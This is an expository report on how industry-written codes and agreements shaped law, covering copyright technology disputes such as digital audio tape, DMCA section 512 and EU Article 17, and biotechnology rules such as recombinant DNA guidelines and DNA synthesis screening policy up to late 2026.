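Digital audio tape (DAT), which went on sale in Japan in 1987, let people copy a compact disc, and then copy the copy, without losing quality. American record companies threatened to sue anyone who sold the recorders. They also asked Congress to require a device called Copycode, which would have stopped the recorders from copying specially treated music. The National Bureau of Standards tested Copycode and reported in 1988 that it harmed the sound and was easy to defeat.

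In Athens in 1989, the record companies and electronics makers agreed on a milder device, the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS). Each digital recording carried a code indicating whether it was protected and whether it was an original. People could use an SCMS recorder to make any number of copies of a protected disc they owned, but the recorder marked each one as a copy, and other SCMS recorders would not copy it.

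The two industries recommended SCMS to governments, and a bill to require it followed in February 1990. One of the bill's sponsors said in the Congressional Record (1990) that it "embodies this landmark compromise". The industries also supplied the specifications, which Waxman published in *Technical Reference Document for the Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990* (1990). Sony began selling SCMS recorders in the United States that summer, before any law required the system.

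The bill failed because the Athens negotiators had left out songwriters and music publishers, who wanted royalties. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1990, a senator acknowledged that the bill offered "only a technological fix" and didn't deal with royalty payments. That July, the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several publishers sued Sony. They settled in 1991, after the electronics makers accepted a royalty of 2% on digital recorders and 3% on blank media, a third of which would go to songwriters and publishers. In return, the new bill, which became the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, barred copyright suits over consumers' noncommercial copying of music.

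The House text in the Congressional Record (1992) bans digital recorders that don't conform to the "Serial Copy Management System" or an equivalent. This is a very clear case of codification because the statute names the industries' own system.

It also shows how narrow an industry agreement written into law can be. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format. Owners copied songs from a disc to a computer and then to the Rio. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, sued, arguing that the Rio needed SCMS and that Diamond owed royalties.

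In June 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the Audio Home Recording Act didn't cover Diamond's Rio music player. The act covers devices that copy from a "digital music recording", a term that excludes objects that also hold computer programs. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which also holds programs. The computer was exempt too, because copying music wasn't its main purpose. The act did cover digital tape recorders, but few consumers ever bought them, so it ended up regulating a minor product and not the players that people bought.

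### The safe harbour for online services

Section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, came out of another negotiation. *Digital Copyright* (Litman, 2006) recounts the bargaining over the wider act. Record companies, film studios and publishers wanted a law against breaking digital locks. Telephone companies and online services such as AOL feared liability for whatever their subscribers copied, and they had enough influence to hold up the bill. In early 1998 Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, oversaw three months of talks between the two sides.

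Under their compromise, a company that hosts users' files isn't liable for damages if it didn't know about an infringement and promptly removes a file when the copyright owner sends a notice. The user can object, and the host can then restore the file unless the owner sues. The company must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

No earlier voluntary code contained the terms of section 512, so the section is evidence that industries can write a statute, but not that lawmakers adopt principles an industry has already written. It lasted better than the tape law because it covers functions, such as hosting and linking, rather than a product. Google was less than two months old when section 512 became law and YouTube didn't exist, yet both later relied on it.

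The negotiators left the choice of "standard technical measures" for later. Copyright owners use these measures to identify or protect their works, and a service must accommodate them to keep its protection. A measure qualifies only if copyright owners and service providers developed it by broad consensus, in an open and voluntary process involving several industries. It must also be available to everyone on reasonable terms and not impose substantial costs on service providers.

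When the Copyright Office studied section 512 in 2020, no measure had qualified in the 22 years since the law passed. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512*, lists such measures among areas of "untapped potential" and recommends that the industries and government give them more attention. The study proposed no wholesale changes.

The clause probably failed because it gave service providers a veto. They already had legal protection, and agreeing to a measure would only have added a condition to it. No agency could approve a measure without consensus, whereas the FTC can approve industry codes under the children's privacy law. In 2021, Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy asked the U.S. Copyright Office to look further into the problem, according to the Office's *Standard Technical Measures and Section 512*. In 2022 they introduced a bill that would have let the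 government designate measures itself, but it didn't pass.

### Copy protection that stayed voluntary

Record companies tried again to agree on copy protection after the Rio appeared. In December 1998 they launched the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), which more than 180 music, electronics and computer companies eventually joined. Its first specification, in July 1999, covered portable players. The players would accept music in any format at first, but a later upgrade would screen out new pirated songs by looking for a watermark, an inaudible signal in the recording.

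In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to try to remove its four proposed watermarks. A team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten reported that it had defeated all of them. SDMI suspended its work in May 2001, saying that its members couldn't agree on a screening technology.

Senator Ernest Hollings then tried to force an agreement. His March 2002 bill would have given the industries a year to choose a copy-protection standard, which the FCC would make compulsory. If they failed, the FCC would write one itself. Computer and electronics companies strongly opposed the bill, and in January 2003 the RIAA joined two technology trade groups in a statement of principles against government-mandated copy protection. The film studios still wanted a mandate, but the bill died. Losing the record companies' support can't have helped, although the technology companies might well have stopped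 the bill anyway.

### The file-sharing companies' code

The companies behind file-sharing software were not party to any of these negotiations. Their programs let users copy files directly from one another's computers, and much of what people copied was music they hadn't paid for. In July 2003 several of the companies formed a trade association, P2P United, to take part in policymaking (P2P United, *P2P File-Sharing Workshop*, 2005). The association published a code of conduct that September, three weeks after record companies sued 261 individual users.

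The code required members to tell users prominently that infringement was forbidden and could lead to civil or criminal penalties, according to The Register (2003). Members would also help the police find people who shared child pornography, and make it easier for users to keep private files private. Six companies signed, including Grokster, LimeWire and StreamCast, which made Morpheus, but Kazaa, the largest network, did not. WORLD's *Damage control* noted that the companies gave no hint that they would filter files, and that they wanted Congress to change the law that exposed downloaders to lawsuits.

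Warnings demanded little of the companies and would have left their business intact. The code therefore resembled the low-sacrifice announcements that governments ignore in the signalling model, and legislators more or less ignored it. In November 2003 six senators wrote to the signatories, telling them to obey copyright law and stop the distribution of pornography on their networks. The trade association called its critics "sincere but misinformed" (Mark, 2003, *P2Ps Respond to Senate Criticism*). In August 2004 the association also received a letter from 47 attorneys general.

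The main dispute was over filtering. The RIAA said that software could already block copyrighted songs. Internet News' *RIAA v. P2P* reports that P2P United's director replied that filters worked on a network with a central index, like the original Napster, but not on decentralised ones. An independent security researcher agreed, because users could defeat a filter by encrypting files. The file-sharing companies may therefore have been right that they couldn't provide the filtering the music industry wanted, but that left them with little to offer in negotiations.

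Congress didn't pass a law either. In June 2004 Hatch introduced a bill to make companies liable for inducing others to infringe copyright. Electronics makers and internet companies thought it would threaten products like the iPod. Hatch asked the two sides to agree on a text, and when their talks failed that October, he dropped the bill.

The Supreme Court settled the matter in June 2005, when it held unanimously in *MGM v. Grokster* that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting that use. As evidence of this aim, the Court noted that Grokster and StreamCast had courted former Napster users, earned more advertising revenue the more people used their software, and made no attempt to develop filters. It said that failing to filter wouldn't be enough on its own to make a company liable. Warning users, which was the code's main contribution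 on copyright, didn't protect the companies.

Collier (2005) reports in *P2P services going 'legit'* that by September at least five file-sharing companies were seeking terms with the music industry. Grokster shut down in November. The episode is a case of bypassing, except that a court made the new rule.

### Warnings to internet subscribers

Established companies also made agreements that never became law. In July 2011 record companies, film studios and five of the largest American internet providers set up the Copyright Alert System. Copyright owners searched file-sharing networks for infringing files and reported the internet addresses involved to the providers, which warned the subscribers. After several warnings a provider could slow the connection or make the subscriber read about copyright before continuing, but it didn't have to cut anyone off.

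The system began in February 2013 and sent more than 1.3 million warnings in its first ten months. Its members ended it in January 2017, and the film studios' association said it hadn't been designed to deal with the most persistent infringers. Congress never took up the idea, and the parties had little need for a statute because they could run the system by contract.

Canada, by contrast, wrote a similar practice into law. Internet providers there had voluntarily forwarded copyright owners' notices for years, and the Copyright Modernization Act of 2012 required them to do so from January 2015. The Canadian government described the rule as formalising existing industry practice. This is good evidence of codification, although the voluntary practice was a working procedure more than a published set of principles.

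In France, music and film producers, internet providers and the government signed a memorandum in November 2007 under which a new authority would be able to suspend file sharers' internet access, according to the European Commission's *Creative Content Online in the Single Market* (2008). A 2009 law created the authority, known as Hadopi. The Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could cut off someone's access, so parliament passed a second law that year to involve the courts. The government abolished suspension in 2013, though file sharers still received warnings. Because the government had signed the memorandum and promised the law in it, the case is weak evidence of what happens to texts that industry writes alone.

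### From voluntary filters to Article 17

On 18 October 2007, nine media and internet companies published the Principles for User Generated Content Services, a copyright code whose approach to upload filters resembles that of a later law. Disney, Viacom, CBS, Fox and NBC Universal signed as copyright owners, and Microsoft, MySpace, Dailymotion and Veoh signed as operators of video services.

The UGC Principles called for the services to install filters by the end of 2007. A copyright owner would supply reference data for a film or song, say how the service should treat matches, and confirm that it held the rights. The service would compare every upload with the data and block matches before anyone could see them, unless the owner preferred another option such as licensing. It would also search the files it already hosted for matches. Both sides would "accommodate" fair use, the American doctrine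 that permits some unlicensed copying, and work out procedures for people whose uploads were blocked by mistake. In exchange, the owners promised not to sue over infringing files that got through if the service had followed all the principles in good faith.

YouTube, the largest service, refused to join and called such mandates "generally a bad idea", as Out-Law reported. YouTube had announced its own filter three days earlier. EDRi's *Some Internet and media companies push for principles on user content* suggested that YouTube refused because Viacom was suing it and because its filter removed files after they appeared instead of blocking them beforehand.

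The European Commission proposed a filtering duty in 2016. After heavy amendment, it became Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

| | Principles, 2007 | Commission's proposal, 2016 | Article 17, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | "Effective content identification technology" | Measures such as "effective content recognition technologies" | "Best efforts" to keep identified works off the service |
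| Copyright owners' part | Supply reference data | Supply data for identification | Supply "relevant and necessary information" |
| Licences | Optional | Filters expected to encourage them | Service must make best efforts to obtain them |
| Mistaken blocking | Procedures to be agreed | Complaints procedure | Complaints procedure with human review |
| Protection for services that comply | Signatories won't sue | Existing hosting protection unchanged | No liability for unlicensed uploads |
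| Legal force | None | Binding | Binding, with lighter duties for new, small services |

The basic arrangement is the same throughout. Copyright owners identify their works, services try to keep them off their platforms, and users can complain. The Principles and the Commission's proposal match most closely in wording, and the legal scholar Angelopoulos quotes the proposal's phrase in a critique. But "effective" is very common in copyright law, and a drafter describing these filters would need a similar phrase. The final text doesn't mention the technology, although the consumer group BEUC (2019) argued that services would have to use filters to comply.

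The European Commission's 2016 impact assessment doesn't cite the Principles in its analysis of upload services or its annex on filtering technology, where one would expect to find them if they had directly influenced the proposal. In its 2008 paper on online content, published less than three months after the Principles, the Commission recommended the French memorandum and a European charter on online film as examples of cooperation, but didn't mention the Principles in its discussion of user-generated content.

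There is good evidence of a less direct route from the Principles to the law. The European Commission wrote that its preferred option "builds on existing voluntary practices". It reasoned that the law would cost the big services little because most already had filters, and that a small service could buy one from about €900 a month. Its staff listed the systems in use, including YouTube's, which had cost more than $60 million to develop, and the two that Dailymotion used. Dailymotion had helped draft the Principles from the beginning, according to UGC Principles' *Internet and Media Industry Leaders Unveil Principles to Foster Online Innovation* (2007).

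The Commission therefore relied on the filters themselves. The Principles may have encouraged some services to install filters, but Dailymotion was already installing them when it signed, and YouTube built its filter without signing. The Commission might easily have proposed the same law even if nobody had written the Principles.

The services' voluntary action also worked against them. They argued that the Commission should leave the matter alone because they already used filters, but the Commission treated this as proof that a mandate was affordable. This fits Maxwell's warning that a firm which acts voluntarily reveals how cheaply it can comply. The Commission also rejected another round of voluntary talks because the results wouldn't bind anyone.

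The Principles and Article 17 also had different aims. The Principles were mainly about removing infringing videos, whereas the music industry wanted Article 17 because it thought YouTube paid too little for music in users' videos. *The Price of Closing the Value Gap* (Bridy, 2020) describes Article 17 as designed specifically to make YouTube pay. That explains why it requires services to seek licences, which the Principles never did. On this evidence, Article 17 codified a common industry practice and added a duty that was not in the Principles, but there is no documented link between the Principles and the directive.

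### Why established industries did better

Agreements between established industries had a better record than the file-sharing companies' code, partly because they removed opposition. A legislator who takes up a deal between record companies and electronics makers can expect both to support it. The 1990 tape bill failed when one important group was missing from the agreement, and passed two years later after that group had been paid. Hatch's 2004 bill failed when the two sides couldn't agree. P2P United's code was a promise by one side that the other had already rejected.

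Support from both sides doesn't fully explain why some agreements became law, because the Copyright Alert System had it too and stayed private. The two American bargains that became law also protected the parties from people who hadn't signed, which a contract between them couldn't do. Electronics makers needed immunity from lawsuits by every songwriter and record company, and online services needed it from lawsuits by every copyright owner.

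Veoh signed the 2007 Principles, but they did not protect it from Universal Music, which had not signed and had already sued. Veoh won in court under section 512, but the legal costs helped push it into bankruptcy in 2010, before the appeal was over.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to codes. The Athens negotiators set out to get a law, so they would be expected to succeed more often than companies that published a code to avoid one. The file-sharing companies were also defending a business that depended heavily on infringement, and a newcomer with a more respectable product might have been received more favorably.

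YouTube was a newcomer too, and it rejected the established companies' principles without much harm to itself in the United States. Section 512 already protected it, on terms that telephone companies and online services had negotiated seven years before it was founded. YouTube twice defeated Viacom's claims in the trial court, and the companies settled in 2014 while a second appeal was pending. The equivalent protection was less certain in Europe, where the music industry persuaded legislators to change the law.

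## Biotechnology: recombinant DNA guidelines and DNA synthesis screening

The early voluntary rules in biotechnology dealt with safety, whereas record companies, film studios and internet services bargained mainly over money. Scientists, not companies or trade bodies, wrote the most famous of the biotechnology rules.

### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg worried that such bacteria might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance and asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

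Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference recommended that most recombinant DNA experiments go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous ones wait. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The organisers limited the agenda to safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

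In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that built on these recommendations. The guidelines also called for a committee at each research institution to oversee the work (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose NIH funding, but companies without NIH funding could ignore them.

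No trade body wrote the Asilomar text, so it isn't a case of industry principles shaping the law. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, didn't exist until 1976. The case is still a useful comparison because the biologists, like firms, were writing rules for their own work, and many hoped to avoid stricter rules from outside. But the agency that took up their recommendations already funded their research and relied on their advice, an advantage few trade bodies have. It could therefore make the rules a condition of its grants within 16 months, without asking Congress.

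### Why Congress didn't pass a law

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a statute on recombinant DNA research that would cover private companies too. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created an independent national commission to regulate the research. Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to regulate it, and to limit the power of states and towns to impose stricter rules. University scientists lobbied hard, especially against Kennedy's bill. Kennedy gave up on it in late 1977, Rogers's effort failed in 1978, and Congress never passed a general law regulating the research.

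Some towns and states wrote the NIH guidelines into law. Harvard's plans for a new laboratory led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to halt the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in July 1976 while a panel of residents studied them. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that made the guidelines compulsory there and added some safeguards. Maryland and New York passed state laws that relied on the guidelines. These are clear cases of codification, though the guidelines were a federal text that scientists had inspired.

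Elsewhere, companies complied voluntarily. Drug makers said they would follow the guidelines, but they objected to disclosing trade secrets. They also objected to a ten-litre limit on some cultures, which was a serious obstacle to commercial production. In 1980 the NIH set up a procedure for companies to register their safety committees and submit plans for confidential review, but it had no power to punish companies that did not take part.

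By then the NIH was relaxing the guidelines, because the hazards looked much smaller than biologists had feared. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the industry's products among the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the EPA, mostly under statutes they already enforced. This ruled out a general biotechnology law for the time being.

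Historians disagree about how much the voluntary rules contributed to the absence of a statute. Charles Weiner stressed that scientists chose self-regulation partly to keep outsiders from regulating them, so the absence of a statute would mean their strategy succeeded. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) gives more weight to biologists' later campaign against the bills. In her account, they persuaded legislators that new evidence showed the risks were small, although that evidence was narrower than they implied. Berg, who took part in the conference, later credited it with allowing a contentious technology to flourish.

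The timing fits Wright's account better. The guidelines came before the bills and didn't prevent them. If anything, they gave legislators a draft, since the obvious next step was to extend the same rules to industry. The estimate of the danger and the amount of lobbying both changed between early 1977 and late 1978. Still, without the NIH guidelines, Congress would probably have found it harder to avoid passing a law. The guidelines may have helped prevent one, but they were at most one cause among several.

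### Why companies check orders for DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences their customers send, and almost all of those customers want it for ordinary research. But in 2002, scientists in New York State reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. Governments had tried to keep dangerous pathogens out of the wrong hands by controlling who could hold samples, and now the companies that sold DNA needed controls too.

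Some DNA synthesis companies had already started screening orders. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Blue Heron Biotechnology, an American company, tested software that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens on a federal control list. Companies also had legal reasons to be careful. Some genetic material was itself on the control list, so a company could be liable for selling it to someone without authorisation. A 2004 statute made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to make the smallpox virus without permission. The statute's definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine, and companies feared that one routine order could implicate them in a serious crime. In June 2006, the *Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by mail.

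The federal government had guidelines for scientists who worked with recombinant DNA but none for the companies that supplied them, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium. Epstein and colleagues write that its founders wanted to lobby for sensible regulation, avoid more laws like the one on smallpox, and have strong rules in place before anything went wrong. The companies were therefore trying from the start to influence a law more than to prevent one. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

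### Two industry codes in one month

In 2007 five German companies set up their own group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). Under its draft code, software would compare every order with a public database, and a human expert would examine the closest match. Experts were expensive and the price of DNA was falling. In July 2009 two larger companies, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper system that would check orders automatically against a prepared list. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the cheaper system was less thorough than the screening many companies already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

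The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009. Sixteen days later GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other companies announced the new International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and a protocol that, like the IASB's code, required human review. The two codes were now very similar. The companies competed on price but did not settle on the cheaper screening method. They knew that federal officials were working on their own guidance, which probably made a weak code look like a bad investment.

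The five companies had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Eight days after their announcement, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance that recommended much the same steps. HHS published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. It was voluntary, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the world's first national guidance of its kind.

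### The protocol and the official texts

In 2023, HHS replaced its guidance with the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which covers synthetic DNA and RNA. The White House issued a mandatory policy for federally funded research in November 2026.

| | Consortium protocol, 2009 | US guidance, 2010 | US guidance, 2023 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
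| Material covered | Synthetic genes | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA | DNA and RNA |
| What screening looks for | Regulated pathogens and toxins | Regulated pathogens and toxins | Also harmful sequences from unregulated organisms | Sequences on a federal list |
| Customers | Establish identity; extra care over regulated genes | Verify identity; look for warning signs | Also verify legitimacy if the order raises concern | Verify customers |
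| Records | At least 8 years | 8 years | 3 years, or 8 if possible | At least 8 years |
| Suspicious orders | Company may refuse and notify authorities | Contact the FBI if doubts remain | Contact federal authorities in some cases | Report to federal authorities |
| Who follows it | Consortium members | Suppliers, voluntarily | Suppliers, resellers, equipment makers and users, voluntarily | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers who want their business |

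Every official text includes the protocol's basic procedure, in which a company checks the order and the customer, investigates anything worrying and keeps a record. But the government may have got it elsewhere. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening all orders. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common standards for screening, record keeping and customer checks, three years before the consortium published its protocol.

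Even the details that match are poor evidence of copying. HHS chose the unusual eight-year period for keeping records because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges under a law on biological agents, and the companies may have had the same law in mind. The consortium's 2017 protocol limited sales of regulated sequences to "bona fide" laboratories and researchers, and the 2023 guidance used the same term, but the term also appears in that law.

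Epstein and colleagues report that HHS developed the 2010 guidance in the context of existing industry protocols. In January 2010 the consortium called the draft largely consistent with its own text. Its members had been consulting the FBI and two federal departments for more than three years, so each side probably knew what the other was planning. This suggests that officials and companies worked out the procedure together, with the companies contributing the practical experience. Some people in the industry complained that the official guidance was less strict than what they were already doing.

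Later the government took the lead. It asked for comments in 2020 and received 15, then asked for comments on a draft in 2022 and received 26, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. The government's resulting text went well beyond the consortium's protocol, and in September 2024 the consortium revised its protocol to match. The consortium has since described its first protocol as a response to the 2010 guidance, although it announced the protocol 11 months before the guidance.

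A 2022 California law makes the clearest legal use of the industry's text. It requires the California State University system to write guidance for buying synthetic genes from suppliers with safeguards, and to consider adopting the consortium's criteria. The law names a private protocol, which is strong evidence of influence, but it applies only to purchasing by public universities.

### Conditions on research money

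Governments can make voluntary rules compulsory by attaching them to grants, without passing a law. The NIH did this with its recombinant DNA guidelines in 1976. For synthetic DNA, researchers who take public money must buy from suppliers that screen orders, and suppliers comply to keep these customers.

The 2006 advisory board recommended a funding condition, so the idea didn't come from the consortium's protocol. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, found that suppliers widely followed the voluntary guidance. It thought such a condition would still be a strong incentive, because federally funded scientists made up a very large share of American customers.

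President Biden ordered a framework for screening DNA synthesis orders in October 2023, as part of an executive order on AI. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set out the terms in April 2024, and the White House published a final version that September. Suppliers would attest to their own compliance. After comments from outside experts and companies, the final version was narrower than the draft, covering only those sequences from regulated organisms that were known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

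The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, but President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January. On 5 May he ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework by August and to produce a plan by November for covering privately funded buyers. The replacement was 15 months late. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that, in the meantime, some scientists thought the 2023 guidance still applied while others thought it no longer did. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to put the funding condition into a statute so that it would survive a change of president.

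The new policy finally came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, says it is much stricter than the 2024 framework in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers will need certification and must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must block any job that a verified tool hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding at once and can't get more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university.

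A funding condition with penalties like these is close to regulation, but it doesn't reach companies or individuals who spend private money. It also depends on the government's willingness to enforce it. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. The president who can impose such a condition can also remove it, as the 2024 framework showed.

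The condition may have more effect abroad than its legal scope suggests. Buyers in the United States account for roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have to screen their orders, and may find it simpler to screen everyone's. China has no national rules on screening, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the consortium.

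### Why the companies asked for a law

Companies that follow the protocol pay for software and for experts to examine doubtful orders. As DNA gets cheaper, screening makes up a larger share of the price, and a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less. According to NTI, the preamble to the White House's 2026 policy acknowledges this problem. ARI (2026) reports that the consortium and leading companies have long wanted compulsory rules so that all suppliers face the same requirements. A trade body can't impose such rules on companies that never joined it. The DMA's no-call list and the advertising networks' code had the same weakness. By 2024 most large suppliers screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

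Firms that screen also bear some of the risk created by those that don't. If someone used commercial DNA to cause an outbreak, customers and legislators would probably not distinguish careful suppliers from careless ones. In online advertising, by contrast, one network's broken promise rarely threatened the others' business.

Companies also wanted the government to make decisions they found hard to make themselves. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents complained that without an official list of dangerous sequences, suppliers applied the guidance inconsistently. An official list would spare companies from deciding what counts as dangerous, and following a recognised standard would give them a better defence if something went wrong. A federal law could also save suppliers from following different rules in different states. When Maryland considered its own screening bill in 2021,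 the state's technology trade council opposed it, arguing that screening should be regulated federally. The bill's sponsors withdrew it.

Large suppliers may also have a less public-spirited reason to support a screening mandate. They already have screening systems, so a mandate would cost them less than it would cost a newcomer, as in economic models of raising rivals' costs. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could favour incumbents, while ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform rules needn't do so. Free screening software should reduce the risk. The two motives are hard to tell apart because a company that wants universal screening for the public's benefit would ask for the same law as one that wants to burden its rivals.

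In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to make screening compulsory for both orders and equipment. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. AI developers had their own interest in screening, since checks on physical DNA would guard against some misuse of their models without restricting the models. Only some of the consortium's members signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), so the letter doesn't show that the whole industry agrees.

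### Bills in Congress

By mid-November 2026 Congress had three main proposals before it but had not made screening compulsory. The most detailed is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would give the Department of Commerce a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States, regardless of who pays. Suppliers would face audits and surprise tests. A court could fine an individual who broke the rules up to $500,000 and a company up to $750,000. Twist and Ginkgo, two large American biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills.

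A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants lawmakers to combine it with the Senate bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

The third proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would keep screening voluntary and have NIST support the development of standards. House leaders put it on the floor schedule in July. In *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the House Science Committee promotes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Industry usually wanted this sort of bill in earlier disputes over privacy, but here several leading companies are asking for more regulation than some legislators want.

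If the Senate bill passed, it would give companies the law they asked for by codifying the procedure they developed with the government. But they would lose much of their control over the details, and the consortium would have no formal role. The children's privacy law let the FTC approve industry codes as safe harbours, while the Senate bill has no such provision and doesn't mention the consortium or its protocol. The Commerce Department would choose the list of dangerous sequences after consulting experts from industry and elsewhere, and the new rules would replace any existing voluntary federal guidelines.

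### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins noted in October 2026 that the British guidance still had no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding condition.

The European Union is closer to a general mandate. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed the European Biotech Act, which would require every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders and check customers. National authorities would audit suppliers, and the most serious breaches could cost a company up to 5% of its annual worldwide revenue. The screening duty is a small part of a package that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as mainly a way to make European biotechnology more competitive. In the proposal,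 published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argues that companies don't compete on equal terms when countries have different screening rules or none, an argument that American suppliers would recognise.

On 16 June 2026, EU health ministers held their first debate on the regulation that contains the screening duty, but they agreed a position only on an accompanying directive, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to pass in 2027. Some of the pressure is for stricter terms. The EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups wants governments to license the customers who may receive the most dangerous products, as they do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs (EESC, 2026). The consortium's protocol let suppliers decide which customers could receive those products.

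## Whether the firms that write the rules gain from them

A DNA supplier that already screens its orders could comply with a screening law more easily than a newcomer could. Critics of industry-written rules often go further and say that established firms write them to keep competitors out. Their complaint combines three claims: established firms write the rules, the rules cost smaller rivals more, and the market becomes more concentrated as a result. Any of these can be true without the others, and the evidence for each comes mostly from different cases.

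### Who writes the rules

Sometimes there is a record of a company drafting a law. An Amazon lobbyist, for example, wrote the first draft of Virginia's privacy law. Usually, researchers have to infer companies' influence by comparing what they ask for with what they get. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies for expertise, although those companies have an interest in the outcome.

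Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one version of this worry, that companies gain control by supplying officials with more technical information than anyone else can. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law.

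This is evidence against the idea that companies capture AI rules through written comments alone. But it measures what agencies received, not what they did with it, and it excludes private meetings. Earlier research on other subjects is divided. Tran and colleagues cite several studies in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but also an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

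### What a filter costs YouTube and its rivals

Copyright filtering is the clearest example of a requirement that burdens small firms more than large ones. By November 2018, Google had invested more than $100 million in Content ID, YouTube's filter, including staff and computing (Google, 2018). A rival can spend less by renting a filter. The European Commission estimated the price at €900 a month, but the supplier, Audible Magic, offered that price only for audio, and only to services with fewer than 5,000 song files a month. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that medium-sized file-hosting companies were paying Audible Magic $10,000 to $50,000 a month.

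Analysys Mason (2018), a consultancy, estimated the cost of filtering for a hypothetical start-up with 3 million users who each upload two files a month. At €0.04 per check, filtering would cost €240,000 a month, which is 4% of the start-up's revenue and €0.08 per user. YouTube had 1.9 billion monthly visitors in 2018, so Google's $100 million came to about five cents per visitor in total. Google's figure is a minimum and the start-up is not a real company, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

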